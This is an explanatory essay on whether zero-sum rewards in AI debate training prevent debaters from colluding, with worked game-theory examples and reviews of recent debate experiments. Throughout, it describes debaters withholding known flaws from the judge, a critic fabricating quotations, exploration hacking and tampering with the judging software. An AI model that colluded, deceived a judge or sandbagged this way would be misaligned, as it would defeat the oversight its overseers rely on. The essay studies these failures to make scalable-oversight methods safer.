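# Does zero-sum debate training rule out collusion between AI debaters?

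## Debate training and the claim that debaters cannot collude

Debate training is a method for training AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two systems, the debaters, argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and the loser loses as much reward as the winner gains. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

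Debate is designed to help people give feedback on AI answers they cannot evaluate alone. Developers shape AI models partly through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns reward, and somebody has to decide what earns reward. For some tasks, a person can show the model what to do. For others, the person cannot do the task but can recognise success, as when a simulated robot performs a backflip. In harder cases, an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to spot. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the reply to that criticism. In a debate, the systems continue raising objections until they reach something the person can judge.

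Debate depends on the debaters opposing each other. If both preferred to mislead the judge, the judge would have no one else to ask. They are usually said to have no reason to do this because the game is zero-sum. The two rewards always add up to zero, so no joint plan can leave both debaters better off. How well this argument applies to an actual training run depends on conditions it assumes.

### The rules of the game

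In its simplest version the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater won.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each debater does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

The judge works from plain instructions. Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

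The debaters learn by self-play, in which a model plays against itself or a copy of itself. Go programs reached superhuman strength this way. The hope is that as one debater gets better at arguing, the other has to improve too. After training, the model no longer needs to debate and can stop at step 2, giving only its answer. If a falsehood regularly survives debates in training, the model may go on telling it afterwards, when there is no opponent to challenge it.

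Current training runs often fix the roles. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model on mathematics problems. One debater, the proposer, writes a solution, and the other, the critic, argues that it is wrong. A weaker Gemini model, which stays fixed during training, judges each debate by voting eight times. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. The rewards add up to one instead of zero, but the incentives are the same because each debater can still gain only what the other loses. A single model plays both roles under different prompts, and in each role it reasons privately before writing the text that its opponent and the judge can read.

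### Why the judge needs both debaters

Irving and colleagues explain the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The judge had not considered this and now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and the judge leans towards Bali again. The exchange ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns.

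The judge changed sides twice, each time because of a fact that only a debater supplied. The judge might have felt ready to decide at each stage, because Bali could have looked obviously right after the opening answers, and Alaska could have after the passport objection.

The debate also leaves out nearly everything relevant to the question. Nobody compares the beaches or mentions that Alaska is pleasant in summer. If Alice switched to proposing Hawaii, she should lose, since Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible points and counterpoints as a huge branching tree, and the judge sees only one path through it. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if each debater chose its strongest available move at every step. They compare it to Go, where a beginner can learn something about an opening move by watching two strong players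 finish the game and counting the score. If the players colluded by privately agreeing to leave one corner of the board alone, the score would be much weaker evidence about the opening move, and the beginner would have no way of noticing.

Now suppose that no expedited service exists, so Bali is impossible. If Alice knows about the passport but keeps quiet, the judge books Bali.

A small experiment in the 2018 paper measured how much opposition can help a judge. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two opponents took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had named in advance, accuracy rose to 88.9%. But the experimenters assigned these opposing roles, and both sides picked their moves by search, without any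 training. The result therefore gives no evidence on whether debaters that learn their own behaviour will keep opposing each other.

Irving and colleagues base debate training on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether this is true in a given setting as an empirical question. Even where it is true, the opposing debater still has to refute the lie, which collusion would prevent.

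### Rewards, strategies and equilibrium

The argument against collusion uses a few terms from game theory. A debater's reward is the number that training assigns to it after a debate. Its strategy is its rule for what to say in every situation it might face, including situations that never come up. A strategy may involve chance, so a debater can say different things in the same situation.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In the version of the vacation debate where Bali is impossible, a pair of strategies in which Alice never mentions passports is not an equilibrium, because mentioning them would win her the debate. If the expedited service is available and Bob is ready to cite it, Alice gains nothing from the passport objection. Her silence is then compatible with equilibrium, and it does not harm the judge.

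Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, treat the exchange of arguments, once the question and answers are fixed, as a two-player zero-sum game. By a standard theorem they cite, a player's expected reward is the same in all equilibria of such a game, and this reward is called the value of the game. The theorem applies only to rewards, not to whether the answers are true. Two debaters who split the judge's votes evenly over a true answer get the same rewards as they would by splitting them over a false one. A good debate design therefore needs more than zero-sum rewards. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, count a design as successful only if every equilibrium leads the answering debater to answer almost all questions correctly.

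Real training does not reach an exact equilibrium. Developers can hope at most for an approximate one, a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain more than some small stated amount by changing only its own strategy.

### What counts as collusion

Debaters collude when they jointly keep from the judge something that at least one of them knows and could usefully say, because both prefer the result. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes collusion in general as secretive cooperation at somebody else's expense, and notes the usual distinction between explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, where they do not. Debaters can collude tacitly, without any secret message, by staying silent about a flaw in the opponent's case.

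They also warn that it can be hard to ascribe intent to simpler AI systems. But "knows" and "prefer" need not imply much about a system's psychology. We can say that a debater knows of a flaw if it readily points the flaw out when asked about it outside the debate, and that it prefers a result if it keeps steering towards that result when circumstances change. An evaluator can run both tests, though neither is perfect.

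Some other behaviour, innocent or not, looks a lot like collusion. For example, Bob might recommend Bali and Alice might not object when given the chance.

She may be silent because Bali is the right answer. The rules allow both debaters to argue for the same thing, and Irving and colleagues see this as a strength because nobody has to lie. In Kenton and colleagues' training run, the critic often conceded early on, and one version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. A developer would want the critic to concede when the solution is correct, but an evaluator needs to know the correct answer from some other source to recognise such a concession.

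The passport problem could also be real without either debater having noticed it. The judge would then get a bad answer, and the transcript may be identical to the one produced by collusion. The two cases differ in what Alice could have said, and an evaluator can look for that difference by asking her about Bali separately. In an extreme case, called an obfuscated argument, a false argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find with the computation available to it, so more honesty would not help.

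Deception by one debater alone is easier to distinguish from collusion. Suppose Alice falsely claims that Bali's airport has closed. If the judge believes her, she gains and Bob loses, so Bob has a strong incentive to expose the lie. Kenton and colleagues saw this kind of deception when they deliberately weakened the judge. The critic made up quotations from the proposer's solution, and the judge was easily swayed. A better judge or another round of rebuttal might fix this serious failure of judging, but neither would help much if both debaters wanted the lie to stand.

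In a zero-sum debate, a debater gives up reward if it stays silent when it could win by speaking. Collusion can persist only if something outside the game makes up for that loss, or if training has failed to teach the debater that speaking earns more reward.

### Where the claim comes from

Irving and colleagues bring up collusion while discussing a different worry, that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They reject the idea of rewarding both debaters whenever both behave honestly, because nobody has a definition of honesty that the training process could apply in advance. In practice, the reward would go to debaters that seem honest, and two debaters could earn it by telling consistent lies. In the vacation case, Bob would recommend Bali, Alice would vouch for the passport office, and both would be rewarded. Alice would risk her own reward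 by telling the truth. Debate depends for its correctness on each side pointing out the other's flaws, so they write that it "requires an adversarial game".

In this passage, Irving and colleagues give a reason to think that shared rewards invite collusion. It does not follow that opposed rewards prevent it, though people often read the passage that way. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, remarks that the 2018 paper mentions the zero-sum aspect only briefly and neither formalises nor analyses the game. This is slightly harsh, since Irving and colleagues do draw one consequence from it, which is that letting debaters remember earlier debates does not change optimal play. That matters for collusion because rivals who meet repeatedly can often sustain cooperation that would collapse in a single encounter. But the paper makes the point in only one sentence,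 and training may not reach optimal play.

The same paper also says the game could stop being zero-sum if a capable debater hacked the debate environment so that both sides would win forever.

### Five questions about a training run

A lot could depend on whether debaters can collude. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a debate-trained AI system to do research inside an AI company. The danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by producing false results. The developer would first have to show that training reached an approximate equilibrium of the whole game. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues think nobody could yet make a strong safety case of this kind.

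Somebody who wants to know whether the zero-sum argument rules out collusion in a given run has five questions to answer:

1. Do the two rewards add up to the same total in every debate, once one counts all bonuses and penalties?
2. Did training bring the debaters close enough to optimal play? OpenAI (2018), in its web announcement of *AI safety via debate*, acknowledged that no theory guarantees this for self-play. A model might also avoid certain well-rewarded behaviour during training so that the behaviour is never reinforced, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues give the example of debaters that hold back good counterarguments because they do not want humans to know about them.
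3. Can the debaters find the flaws that matter, with the computation they have?
4. Does either debater value anything other than the reward for winning, so that losing a debate, or tampering with it, could be worth its while?
5. Does it change anything that one model plays both sides? Irving and colleagues recommend using the same weights for both debaters, so that neither is too strong for the other to refute, and Kenton and colleagues trained theirs that way.

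## What the zero-sum argument proves, and whether the rewards fit it

The claim that debaters cannot collude rests on a short proof. The proof is correct, but it shows less than people tend to think, and it applies to a training run only if the reward code actually makes the debate zero-sum.

### No joint plan raises both rewards

Write r₁ for the first debater's reward and r₂ for the second's, and suppose that r₁ + r₂ = 0 for every transcript a debate could produce. Now let the debaters plan together however they like. They may agree on a script, toss coins or signal to each other in a code the judge cannot read. Whatever they do, their plan leads to various transcripts with various probabilities, and in each transcript the rewards cancel. The expected rewards, which are averages over those transcripts, must cancel too:

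E[r₁] + E[r₂] = E[r₁ + r₂] = 0

If a change of plan raises the first debater's expected reward by 0.3, it lowers the second's by 0.3, so no change can raise both. The proof doesn't depend on how clever the debaters are or how secretly they communicate, and it also holds if their rewards always add up to 1 instead of 0.

A pact could still leave both debaters exactly as well off as they were without it. If the value of the game is v, the first debater can secure an expected reward of at least v however its opponent plays, and the second can secure at least −v. The first debater should therefore leave any pact that gives it less than v. A pact that gives it more than v gives the second debater less than −v, so the second should leave. The remaining pacts give the first debater exactly v and the second exactly −v, and they hold only if neither debater could gain by breaking the pact while the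 other keeps it.

Some pacts pass even this test and can still harm the judge. Suppose the judge cannot follow Alice's passport objection and ignores it. Alice then earns the same whether or not she raises it, so the rewards give her no reason to do so. Opposed rewards prevent the debaters from both gaining by staying silent, but a debater loses reward by withholding a point only if the judge would have responded to it.

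In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) take this point to its extreme by treating competitive debate as "cheap talk", the game theorists' term for messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff. Each debater's reward depends only on the verdict, which depends on what the debaters say. The debaters therefore face the same game whether an answer is true or false. This game has an equilibrium in which their messages carry no information about the truth, so reading the debate doesn't help the judge.

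Chen and colleagues present this as a worst case and accept that other experiments found competitive debate informative. Their result also depends on true and false claims being equally easy to defend. If the judge can check a quotation or a line of algebra, a true objection has an effect that a false one doesn't. Irving and colleagues assume such a difference when they claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

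### Exposing a flaw or staying silent

In a variant of the vacation case, both answers are bad. Only Alice has noticed that the passport problem rules out Bali, and only Bob has noticed that the lodge in Alaska has closed for the season. Each can expose the flaw in the other's answer or stay silent, and for now they choose at the same time. A win is worth +1 and a loss −1. If the judge hears about both flaws, or about neither, each debater wins half the time and has an expected reward of 0. In the table, Alice's expected reward comes first.

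| | Bob stays silent | Bob exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stays silent | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Alice exposes | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Bob stays silent, exposing his flaw earns Alice +1 instead of 0. If Bob exposes her flaw, exposing his earns her 0 instead of −1. Exposing is better by one point either way, so she does not need to guess what Bob will do. The same is true for Bob, so the judge hears about both flaws.

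In a real debate they would take turns, and Bob might threaten to bring up the lodge if Alice brings up the passport. Suppose Alice speaks first and Bob speaks last. If she keeps quiet, he can bring up the lodge and win, because she has no turn left to answer. Against a good opponent, she therefore gets −1 if she keeps quiet and 0 if she brings up the passport. Bob's threat doesn't give her a reason to keep quiet, because he would bring up the lodge either way.

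The game is a little like the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does. But when both suspects confess, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet, so they would want a binding contract to stay silent. Alice and Bob would gain nothing from such a contract, because each gets a reward of 0 whether they both stay silent or both expose each other.

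Debaters have even less to gain from a pact when their roles are fixed. Suppose a critic could cut the proposer's share of the judge's votes from 0.75 to 0.25 by pointing out an error. If the critic stays silent, it loses half a point. The proposer cannot make up that loss within the debate, because only the proposer's solution is under attack. The proof does not cover rewards from outside the debate or imperfect training.

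### Repeated debates

Rivals cooperate more easily when they meet repeatedly, because each can punish a betrayal. Say two firms each earn 3 a month while they keep prices high, and 1 a month in a price war. A firm that undercuts the other might earn 5 for one month, but it then earns 1 instead of 3 in every month that follows. If it cares enough about the future, it keeps its price high.

Suppose Alice and Bob try the same thing. They agree to stay silent about each other's flaws in every debate, and each threatens to expose the other's flaws in all later debates if betrayed. Alice betrays Bob and gets +1. Both then expose everything, and she gets 0 per debate. But she would also have got 0 per debate under the pact, so the punishment takes nothing away from her. Bob has no harsher punishment available, because Alice can secure 0 in each debate by exposing his flaws.

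This is why Irving and colleagues can say that memory of earlier debates leaves optimal play unchanged. They write that any equilibrium of the repeated game is "weakly dominated by a strategy which treats each game as separate", meaning that a debater that ignores the history never does worse and may do better. The reasoning requires the debaters' rewards to add up to the same total in every debate. If mutual silence gives them even slightly more reward than mutual exposure, a debater has something to lose and the threat starts to work.

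### Debaters that predict the judge differently

The equation at the start adds two expected values, and it holds only if both debaters use the same probabilities. Suppose I hate you and offer you a chocolate I believe is poisoned, while you believe it is ordinary. Our goals are completely opposed, but we both want you to eat it because our beliefs about the chocolate differ.

Something similar could happen in a debate that can end early if both sides agree. Alice and Bob each hold an objection they have not yet raised. If the debate continues, both objections will come out, and each expects to win half the time. Alice believes the judge currently favours her, so she would win 60% of the time if the debate stopped now. Bob believes the same about himself. Each expects 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 from stopping and 0 from going on, so they agree to stop, and the judge hears neither objection. Their expected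 rewards add up to 0.4, but their actual rewards will still cancel, so at least one of them has overestimated the chance of winning.

Training should correct most mistakes of this kind. Alice and Bob cannot both win 60% of the debates they cut short, so over many debates whoever was wrong earns less and learns to refuse. Alice might also wonder why Bob is so keen to stop. If the debaters are copies of one model with the same information, they will usually make similar predictions, though private reasoning can still lead them to different conclusions.

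Disagreement is more worrying when the debaters have no experience that could correct it. Suppose they find an untried way to tamper with the judging software. Each might expect the altered software to favour its own side. They could then cooperate on the tampering even though each wants only to win.

The proof also assumes that the debaters want nothing besides their rewards. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) write an AI system's full objective as its performance on the assigned task plus a weight times some hidden objective. If the weight is above zero for either debater, their full objectives need not sum to zero, even when their rewards do.

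### What a third debater changes

With three debaters, the rewards can add up to zero while two debaters gain and the third loses. Suppose Carol joins the vacation debate and recommends Corsica. The winner now earns +2 and each loser −1. All three answers have a flaw. Alice and Bob have each noticed the flaws in the other two answers, but Carol has noticed none.

If Alice and Bob expose every flaw they know, the judge has no reason to favour anyone, so each debater wins a third of the time and has an expected reward of 0. If Alice and Bob attack only Carol, each of them wins half the time and has an expected reward of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.5, while Carol gets −1. The traveller then books a trip with a flaw that one of the debaters knew about.

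Alice could do better still by betraying Bob, since exposing his flaw as well would win her the full +2. But if they will meet again, Bob can punish her by exposing her flaws, which lowers her expected reward from +0.5 to 0 in every later debate. She gains an extra 1.5 from the betrayal and then loses 0.5 per debate, so three more debates cancel her gain. The same threat could not deter her when there were only two debaters.

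Sornwanee finds that debaters can converge on a falsehood without making any deal. In his model, they take turns announcing one of two possible answers, each hearing the earlier announcements, and then argue for the answer they gave. The judge chooses an answer, and one debater picked at random from those who gave it receives the credit, so the total reward is fixed. The debaters also very slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. The side with more debaters wins, and an even split goes to the true answer because it is slightly easier to argue for.

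In this model, two debaters will both tell the truth, because if only one lies, the split is even and the liar loses. Three debaters cannot split evenly. If the first two disagree, the third will share the credit with one other debater whichever side it joins, so its slight preference for lying leads it to join the liar. The second debater can foresee this, so it lies whatever the first does. If the first has lied, the second does better by lying too, and if the first has told the truth, the second can lie and count on the third to join it. The first debater would therefore lose all the credit by telling the truth, so all three lie.

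With four debaters the outcome is truthful again. There is little reason to expect real debates to depend so neatly on whether the number of debaters is odd or even, because little besides the size of each side affects the verdict in this model. In the model, two debaters will both give the false answer if it is slightly easier to argue for, even when both slightly prefer the judge to be right. Having only two debaters prevents coalitions, but it does not correct for a judge who is easier to persuade of falsehoods.

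Irving and colleagues consider a design with many debaters, in which a new pair speaks at each step and the judge decides which of the two did better. A new debater has no motive to defend a lie that an earlier one told. But the judge must assess single statements in the middle of an argument, which can be much harder than assessing the whole. They compare this to Go, where an amateur can see who won but not which moves were mistakes.

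### Auditing the reward code

An evaluator can check the zero-sum condition directly by adding the two debaters' rewards for each debate in a large sample of transcripts and examining any debate where the total differs from the rest. The evaluator should use the rewards that the learning algorithm receives, after all bonuses and penalties. Training logs may contain few ties, timeouts or malformed answers, so the evaluator should also write transcripts by hand that trigger every branch of the reward code.

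If the debaters' total reward varies, that is a warning sign, and the evaluator has to find the cause. If the code doubled one debater's reward in every debate, the total would vary but the debaters would still have exactly opposite interests. The danger arises when both debaters can gain, or both can avoid a loss, by keeping something from the judge.

Many people would find it sensible to have a rule that penalises both debaters if the judge ends up confused. Suppose that, under this rule, Alice has found a serious flaw in Bob's answer, but it is hard to explain. If she says nothing, each wins half the time. If she raises it, there is a 10% chance that the judge becomes confused. In the other 90% of cases, she wins 55% of the time. A win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a draw as 0.5.

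| | Alice's expected reward | Bob's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stays silent | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Alice exposes; confusion counts as a draw | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| Alice exposes; confusion means both lose | 0.495 | 0.405 |

Under the draw rule, exposing the flaw earns Alice 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545, so she speaks. If the rule is instead that both lose, she earns only 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 by exposing it and does better to stay silent. Bob prefers her silence under either rule. The penalty for confusion therefore produces collusion in the full sense, because Alice knows of the flaw and both debaters are better off if the judge never hears of it. Silence is best for Alice even if she considers only her own reward, so the debaters don't need to communicate or trust each other, and ordinary training could easily find this behaviour.

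The effect depends on how much exposing the flaw would help Alice. If it would raise her chance of winning to 55%, she keeps quiet once the risk of confusion exceeds about 9%. If it would raise her chance to 75%, she keeps quiet only once the risk exceeds a third. The penalty mostly discourages debaters from exposing flaws that are subtle or awkward to explain, which are the ones a judge is least likely to spot alone.

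A bonus for reaching agreement, by contrast, gives the debaters a shared interest in silence. Suppose Alice and Bob each get 0.2 whenever neither objects to the other's answer, so that mutual silence in the expose-or-silent game earns each of them 0.2 instead of 0. Exposing is still better within a single debate, because it earns +1 against a silent opponent. But the debaters now face a prisoner's dilemma, since both score higher if both stay silent than if both expose. If they remember past debates and take future rewards into account, they can sustain silence by answering any exposure with exposure in later debates. Exposing first then gains 0.8 once but loses 0.2 in each later debate, so four later debates cancel the gain. Training that rewards each debate separately gives them little reason to look ahead. An evaluator who finds an agreement bonus should therefore check whether rewards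 or memory carry over from one debate to the next.

Rewarding each debater for its own accuracy can also cause trouble if accuracy is measured against the judge's final opinion. Suppose two debaters estimate a probability as 0.5 and 0.9, and the judge settles on 0.6. Their errors are 0.1 and 0.3. If each lost reward in proportion to its own error, both could avoid any loss by giving the same answer and steering the judge towards it, whether or not it was true. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* avoids this with a scoring rule that gives each debater a reward equal to its opponent's error minus its own. The first debater gets 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2 and the second gets −0.2. If they give the same answer, both get 0, so neither gains from agreeing.

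Kenton and colleagues describe their reward code in enough detail to check. The two rewards normally add up to 1, but a debater that fails to produce its private reasoning in the required format receives −1 in place of its whole reward. If the critic does this while the proposer has 0.75 of the votes, the total is −0.25 instead of 1. This exception probably doesn't give the debaters a reason to collude, because each can avoid the penalty without the other's help.

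The other exception, a length penalty, matters more. A debater whose critique or rebuttal exceeds a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words loses reward in proportion to the excess. Suppose, with invented figures, that a critic needs extra words to explain a subtle error, and that the explanation would gain it another 0.10 of the votes but incur a penalty of 0.15. Both the critic and the proposer are better off if the critic leaves the error out. The penalty for confusion has the same effect, but the length penalty applies to flaws that take many words to explain.

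Kenton and colleagues had a good reason to limit the length of the critic's replies. Without the limit, the replies grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards lengthy arguments. They acknowledge that the limit can prevent a critic from explaining an error properly. Cutting off the text at the limit, instead of penalizing extra words, would keep the sum of the rewards at 1 but give the critic no more room. A departure from zero-sum rewards may therefore be worth accepting, but the developer should then test whether the critic leaves out flaws that it points out when it has more space.

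Draws are safe if each debater receives half of the usual total reward, but not if both receive more than that or both receive less. Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary runs with draws did about as well as training without a critic, or worse. That may have nothing to do with collusion, because a draw also gives the debaters less to learn from than a clear verdict.

Debaters' instructions can differ from what their training rewards, so it is necessary to read the reward code too. Kenton and colleagues told the critic in one prompt to be an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and in another to present the strongest evidence against the solution. By late in training the critic behaved the same way under both prompts, rarely conceding and often picking at ambiguities in the wording of the problem. It was rewarded for winning votes, and it learned to ignore the instruction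 to cooperate. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that debaters will be too friendly, but it also means that a friendly prompt will not undo the effects of a badly designed reward.

### The case for cooperative debate

Some researchers deliberately give up zero-sum rewards. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an online proposal for a different debate game, the debater that wins an exchange gains 1 point and the other loses 2. The larger penalty is meant to deter bluffing, so that a debater with no honest reply prefers to concede. The proposal describes an equilibrium in which both sides are honest. But the same penalty can discourage honest objections. If a debater thinks its objection has a 60% chance of convincing the judge, the expected payoff from raising it is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. The expected payoff is positive only when the chance of success is above two thirds.

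More recent work goes further and asks the debaters to help each other find the truth. Critics of competition argue, with experimental evidence, that it rewards persuasion. They say a debater told to win will use a misleading argument if it has no better one, and a weak judge may not notice.

Chen and colleagues had pairs of language models look for errors in answers written by an older model. In the competitive version, each debater had to defend an assigned position. In the cooperative version, called ColMAD, each debater was told to supply evidence the other had missed and accept its correct points. The score, F2, runs from 0 to 100 and gives extra weight to catching every error. Across four model line-ups, each run ten times, cooperative debate scored 12 to 37 points higher than competitive debate. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 as the debaters and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, cooperative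 debate averaged 83.5 and competitive debate averaged 62.1.

Much of that gap comes from how badly competitive debate did. GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 working alone, about 19 points higher than in competitive debate and 2.6 points lower than in cooperative debate. The competitive transcripts were full of invented evidence and overconfident claims. The assigned positions may be partly to blame, because they forced one debater to defend a wrong verdict. The original debate proposal avoids assigning positions.

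Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that cooperative debate is at least as good as competitive debate. The result is weaker than it sounds because they compare the competitive equilibrium that is worst for the judge with the cooperative equilibrium that is best for the judge. They also assume that cooperative debaters are rewarded for how much their messages reveal about the true answer. A developer who could measure that would already know the answer and would not need a debate.

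In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on expert-level science questions and other hard problems. They kept only questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In standard debate, each model had to defend its first answer for up to five turns. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer. Weak judges reached the right answer 62.1% of the time after the cooperative version and 49.2% of the time after standard debate. Cooperation did better in 10 of 12 conditions.

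Standard debate was again a poor way to use the models. Judges were right 57.0% of the time when they read arguments that the two models had written independently. The advantage of cooperation also depended on the judge. The weakest judges did 6.3 points better with cooperation in one comparison, while stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate.

The models' behavior in the cooperative discussions is more relevant to the question of collusion. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when they agreed, GPT-4o-mini as judge accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Nearly all the judge's mistakes must therefore have come from cases where one model persuaded the other to give up the right answer, or where both switched to a wrong one.

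Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and they argue that either method would fail if the models were dishonest. This seems to overlook the case where only one of the two models is dishonest, in which opposed rewards give the other an incentive to expose it and shared rewards do not. Jiang and colleagues do warn that models may settle on a false consensus, and they call for safeguards against "collusive errors".

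Neither team trained its debaters; they only gave the models different instructions. The experiments therefore give good evidence that telling capable models to win an argument can make a weak judge less accurate, but almost no evidence about what cooperative models would learn under training. The most obvious way to train cooperative models would be to reward them when the judge approves their joint answer. Both debaters could then raise their rewards by agreeing on whatever the judge finds easiest to believe.

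## Judging whether training came close enough to optimal play

Zero-sum rewards give a debater a reason to expose any flaw the judge would understand. But it may not learn to do so, because reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that occurs during training.

### How training removes silence

Suppose a critic can recognise a certain kind of algebra mistake but usually doesn't mention it. It gets 0.75 of the judge's votes when it points out the mistake and 0.25 when it stays silent. Early in training, it points out the mistake in 5% of the debates where it occurs, perhaps only because language models' outputs are partly random. Its average reward in those debates is 0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.275.

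Many reinforcement learning algorithms compare each response with an average like this one. A critique that exposes the mistake beats the average by 0.475, so the algorithm makes such critiques much more likely. A silent response falls short by 0.025 and becomes slightly less likely. The critic speaks up more often in the next batch of debates, and this continues until silence is rare. This works even if nobody notices that the critic was holding back, as long as the judge's votes change when it speaks.

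The comparison is clearest when the different responses follow identical earlier turns. Kenton and colleagues do this by stopping a debate at a random turn, sampling several responses for that turn, and continuing each version to a verdict. If one critique of a solution names the mistake and the others don't, the difference in votes mostly reflects the choice of critique.

The same process should break up a tacit pact between debaters. Each debater gains by betraying the other, so a few accidental betrayals are enough to start the process.

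### How silence can survive training

The example began with a critic that spoke up 5% of the time. Suppose instead that it speaks up once in 10,000 such debates on average, and that the training run contains 5,000 of them. The chance that it never speaks up during training is 0.9999 to the power of 5,000, or about 61%. In that case, the algorithm compares only silent responses and has no evidence that speaking up would have earned a higher reward. The critic can therefore stay silent indefinitely even when the rewards are perfectly zero-sum.

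Training may also stop too early. A mistake that appears in 1% of debates gives the critic 1% as many chances to learn as one that appears in every debate. The average reward can level off, and the developer can run out of budget, while the critic is still learning to deal with uncommon mistakes.

Even a debater that has learned to expose lies may lose the ability. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Once neither lies, they get no practice at exposing lies and forget how. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. If the developer stops training at that point, the finished model is one that wins debates by lying. Its opponent isn't colluding, because it no longer recognises the lie, but the judge is still misled.

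Cycles are a familiar problem in competitive training. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who favours rock trains its opponent to favour paper, which makes scissors attractive, and then rock again. *ApproxED* (2023), a paper on computing approximate equilibria, reports that earlier methods usually cycled or diverged. One remedy is to train debaters against a pool of opponents from earlier in training, including some that still lie. Irving and colleagues warn that this may not work, but add that it isn't always needed. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained against such a pool, but later versions did not.

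A developer can look for cycles by having debaters from different stages of a run play each other. Kenton and colleagues did this and saw no clear cycling, though they paired versions only 5% of the run apart. In a slow cycle, each new version may beat the one just before it, so matches between distant versions would also be useful.

### Why near-optimal play allows rare silence

Even training that avoids all these problems ends only near optimal play. An approximate equilibrium limits how much a debater could gain on average over all debates. Buhl and colleagues say explicitly that the model's whole policy, which determines its behaviour in every debate, has to be in equilibrium.

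Suppose a debater loses 0.8 in reward when it stays silent about a certain type of flaw, and it has the chance to point out such a flaw in 1% of debates. If it stays silent every time, it loses an average of 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 per debate. Suppose both debaters do this and otherwise play perfectly. Neither could gain more than 0.008 by changing alone, so the pair is within 0.01 of equilibrium. A developer could prove that the pair was that close and still not know whether the debaters point out these flaws.

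The next table gives the largest share of debates in which a debater could stay silent and remain within 0.01 of its best possible reward. This share is larger when each silence lowers the debater's reward by less.

| Reward lost by each silence | Largest share of debates with silence |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10% |

A debater loses little by not pointing out a flaw if the judge probably wouldn't have followed the objection. Debaters can therefore leave subtle flaws unmentioned much more often than obvious ones.

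How much this matters depends on which debates make up the 1%. A developer may be able to tolerate a random assortment of mathematics problems, but if the 1% consists of every debate about whether some code contains a deliberate security hole, the average is a poor guide to the danger. Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to settings where a small number of wrong answers could not do great harm, and they accept that it does not hold in other settings.

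Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to optimal play will sometimes miss arguments but won't deliberately mislead the judge. They call this "far from a solid argument". In the calculation, a debater loses the same 0.008 whether it overlooked the flaw or withheld it, so we can't tell which happened from how close its reward is to optimal.

### What a safety case would have to establish

In their safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues split the requirement that training reach an approximate equilibrium of the whole game into three claims:

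1. There is a pair of models, small enough to run in practice, that plays at an approximate equilibrium.
2. Training has converged to a local equilibrium, where neither debater can improve through small changes.
3. That local equilibrium is also an approximate equilibrium of the whole game, so large changes would not help much either.

The claim that suitable models exist needs a mathematical proof. Older results about debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, so they don't help developers, whose computing power is limited. Buhl and colleagues want a proof that the debater checking an argument needs at most a polynomial factor more computation than the one making it. This would rule out cases where the checker's disadvantage grows exponentially with problem size.

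Two suggested signs of convergence are that further training brings smaller and smaller returns and that the debaters' outputs look at least roughly reasonable. But two debaters that had settled into silence could show both signs.

If training reaches only a local equilibrium, a debater may still have a much better strategy available. For example, a critic might always complain about a solution's presentation. If it adds a vague hint of a real mathematical objection, the judge finds the critique confusing and the critic loses votes. A complete explanation of the objection would win easily, but training changes the model in small steps. Each small step towards that explanation lowers the reward, so the critic may never get there.

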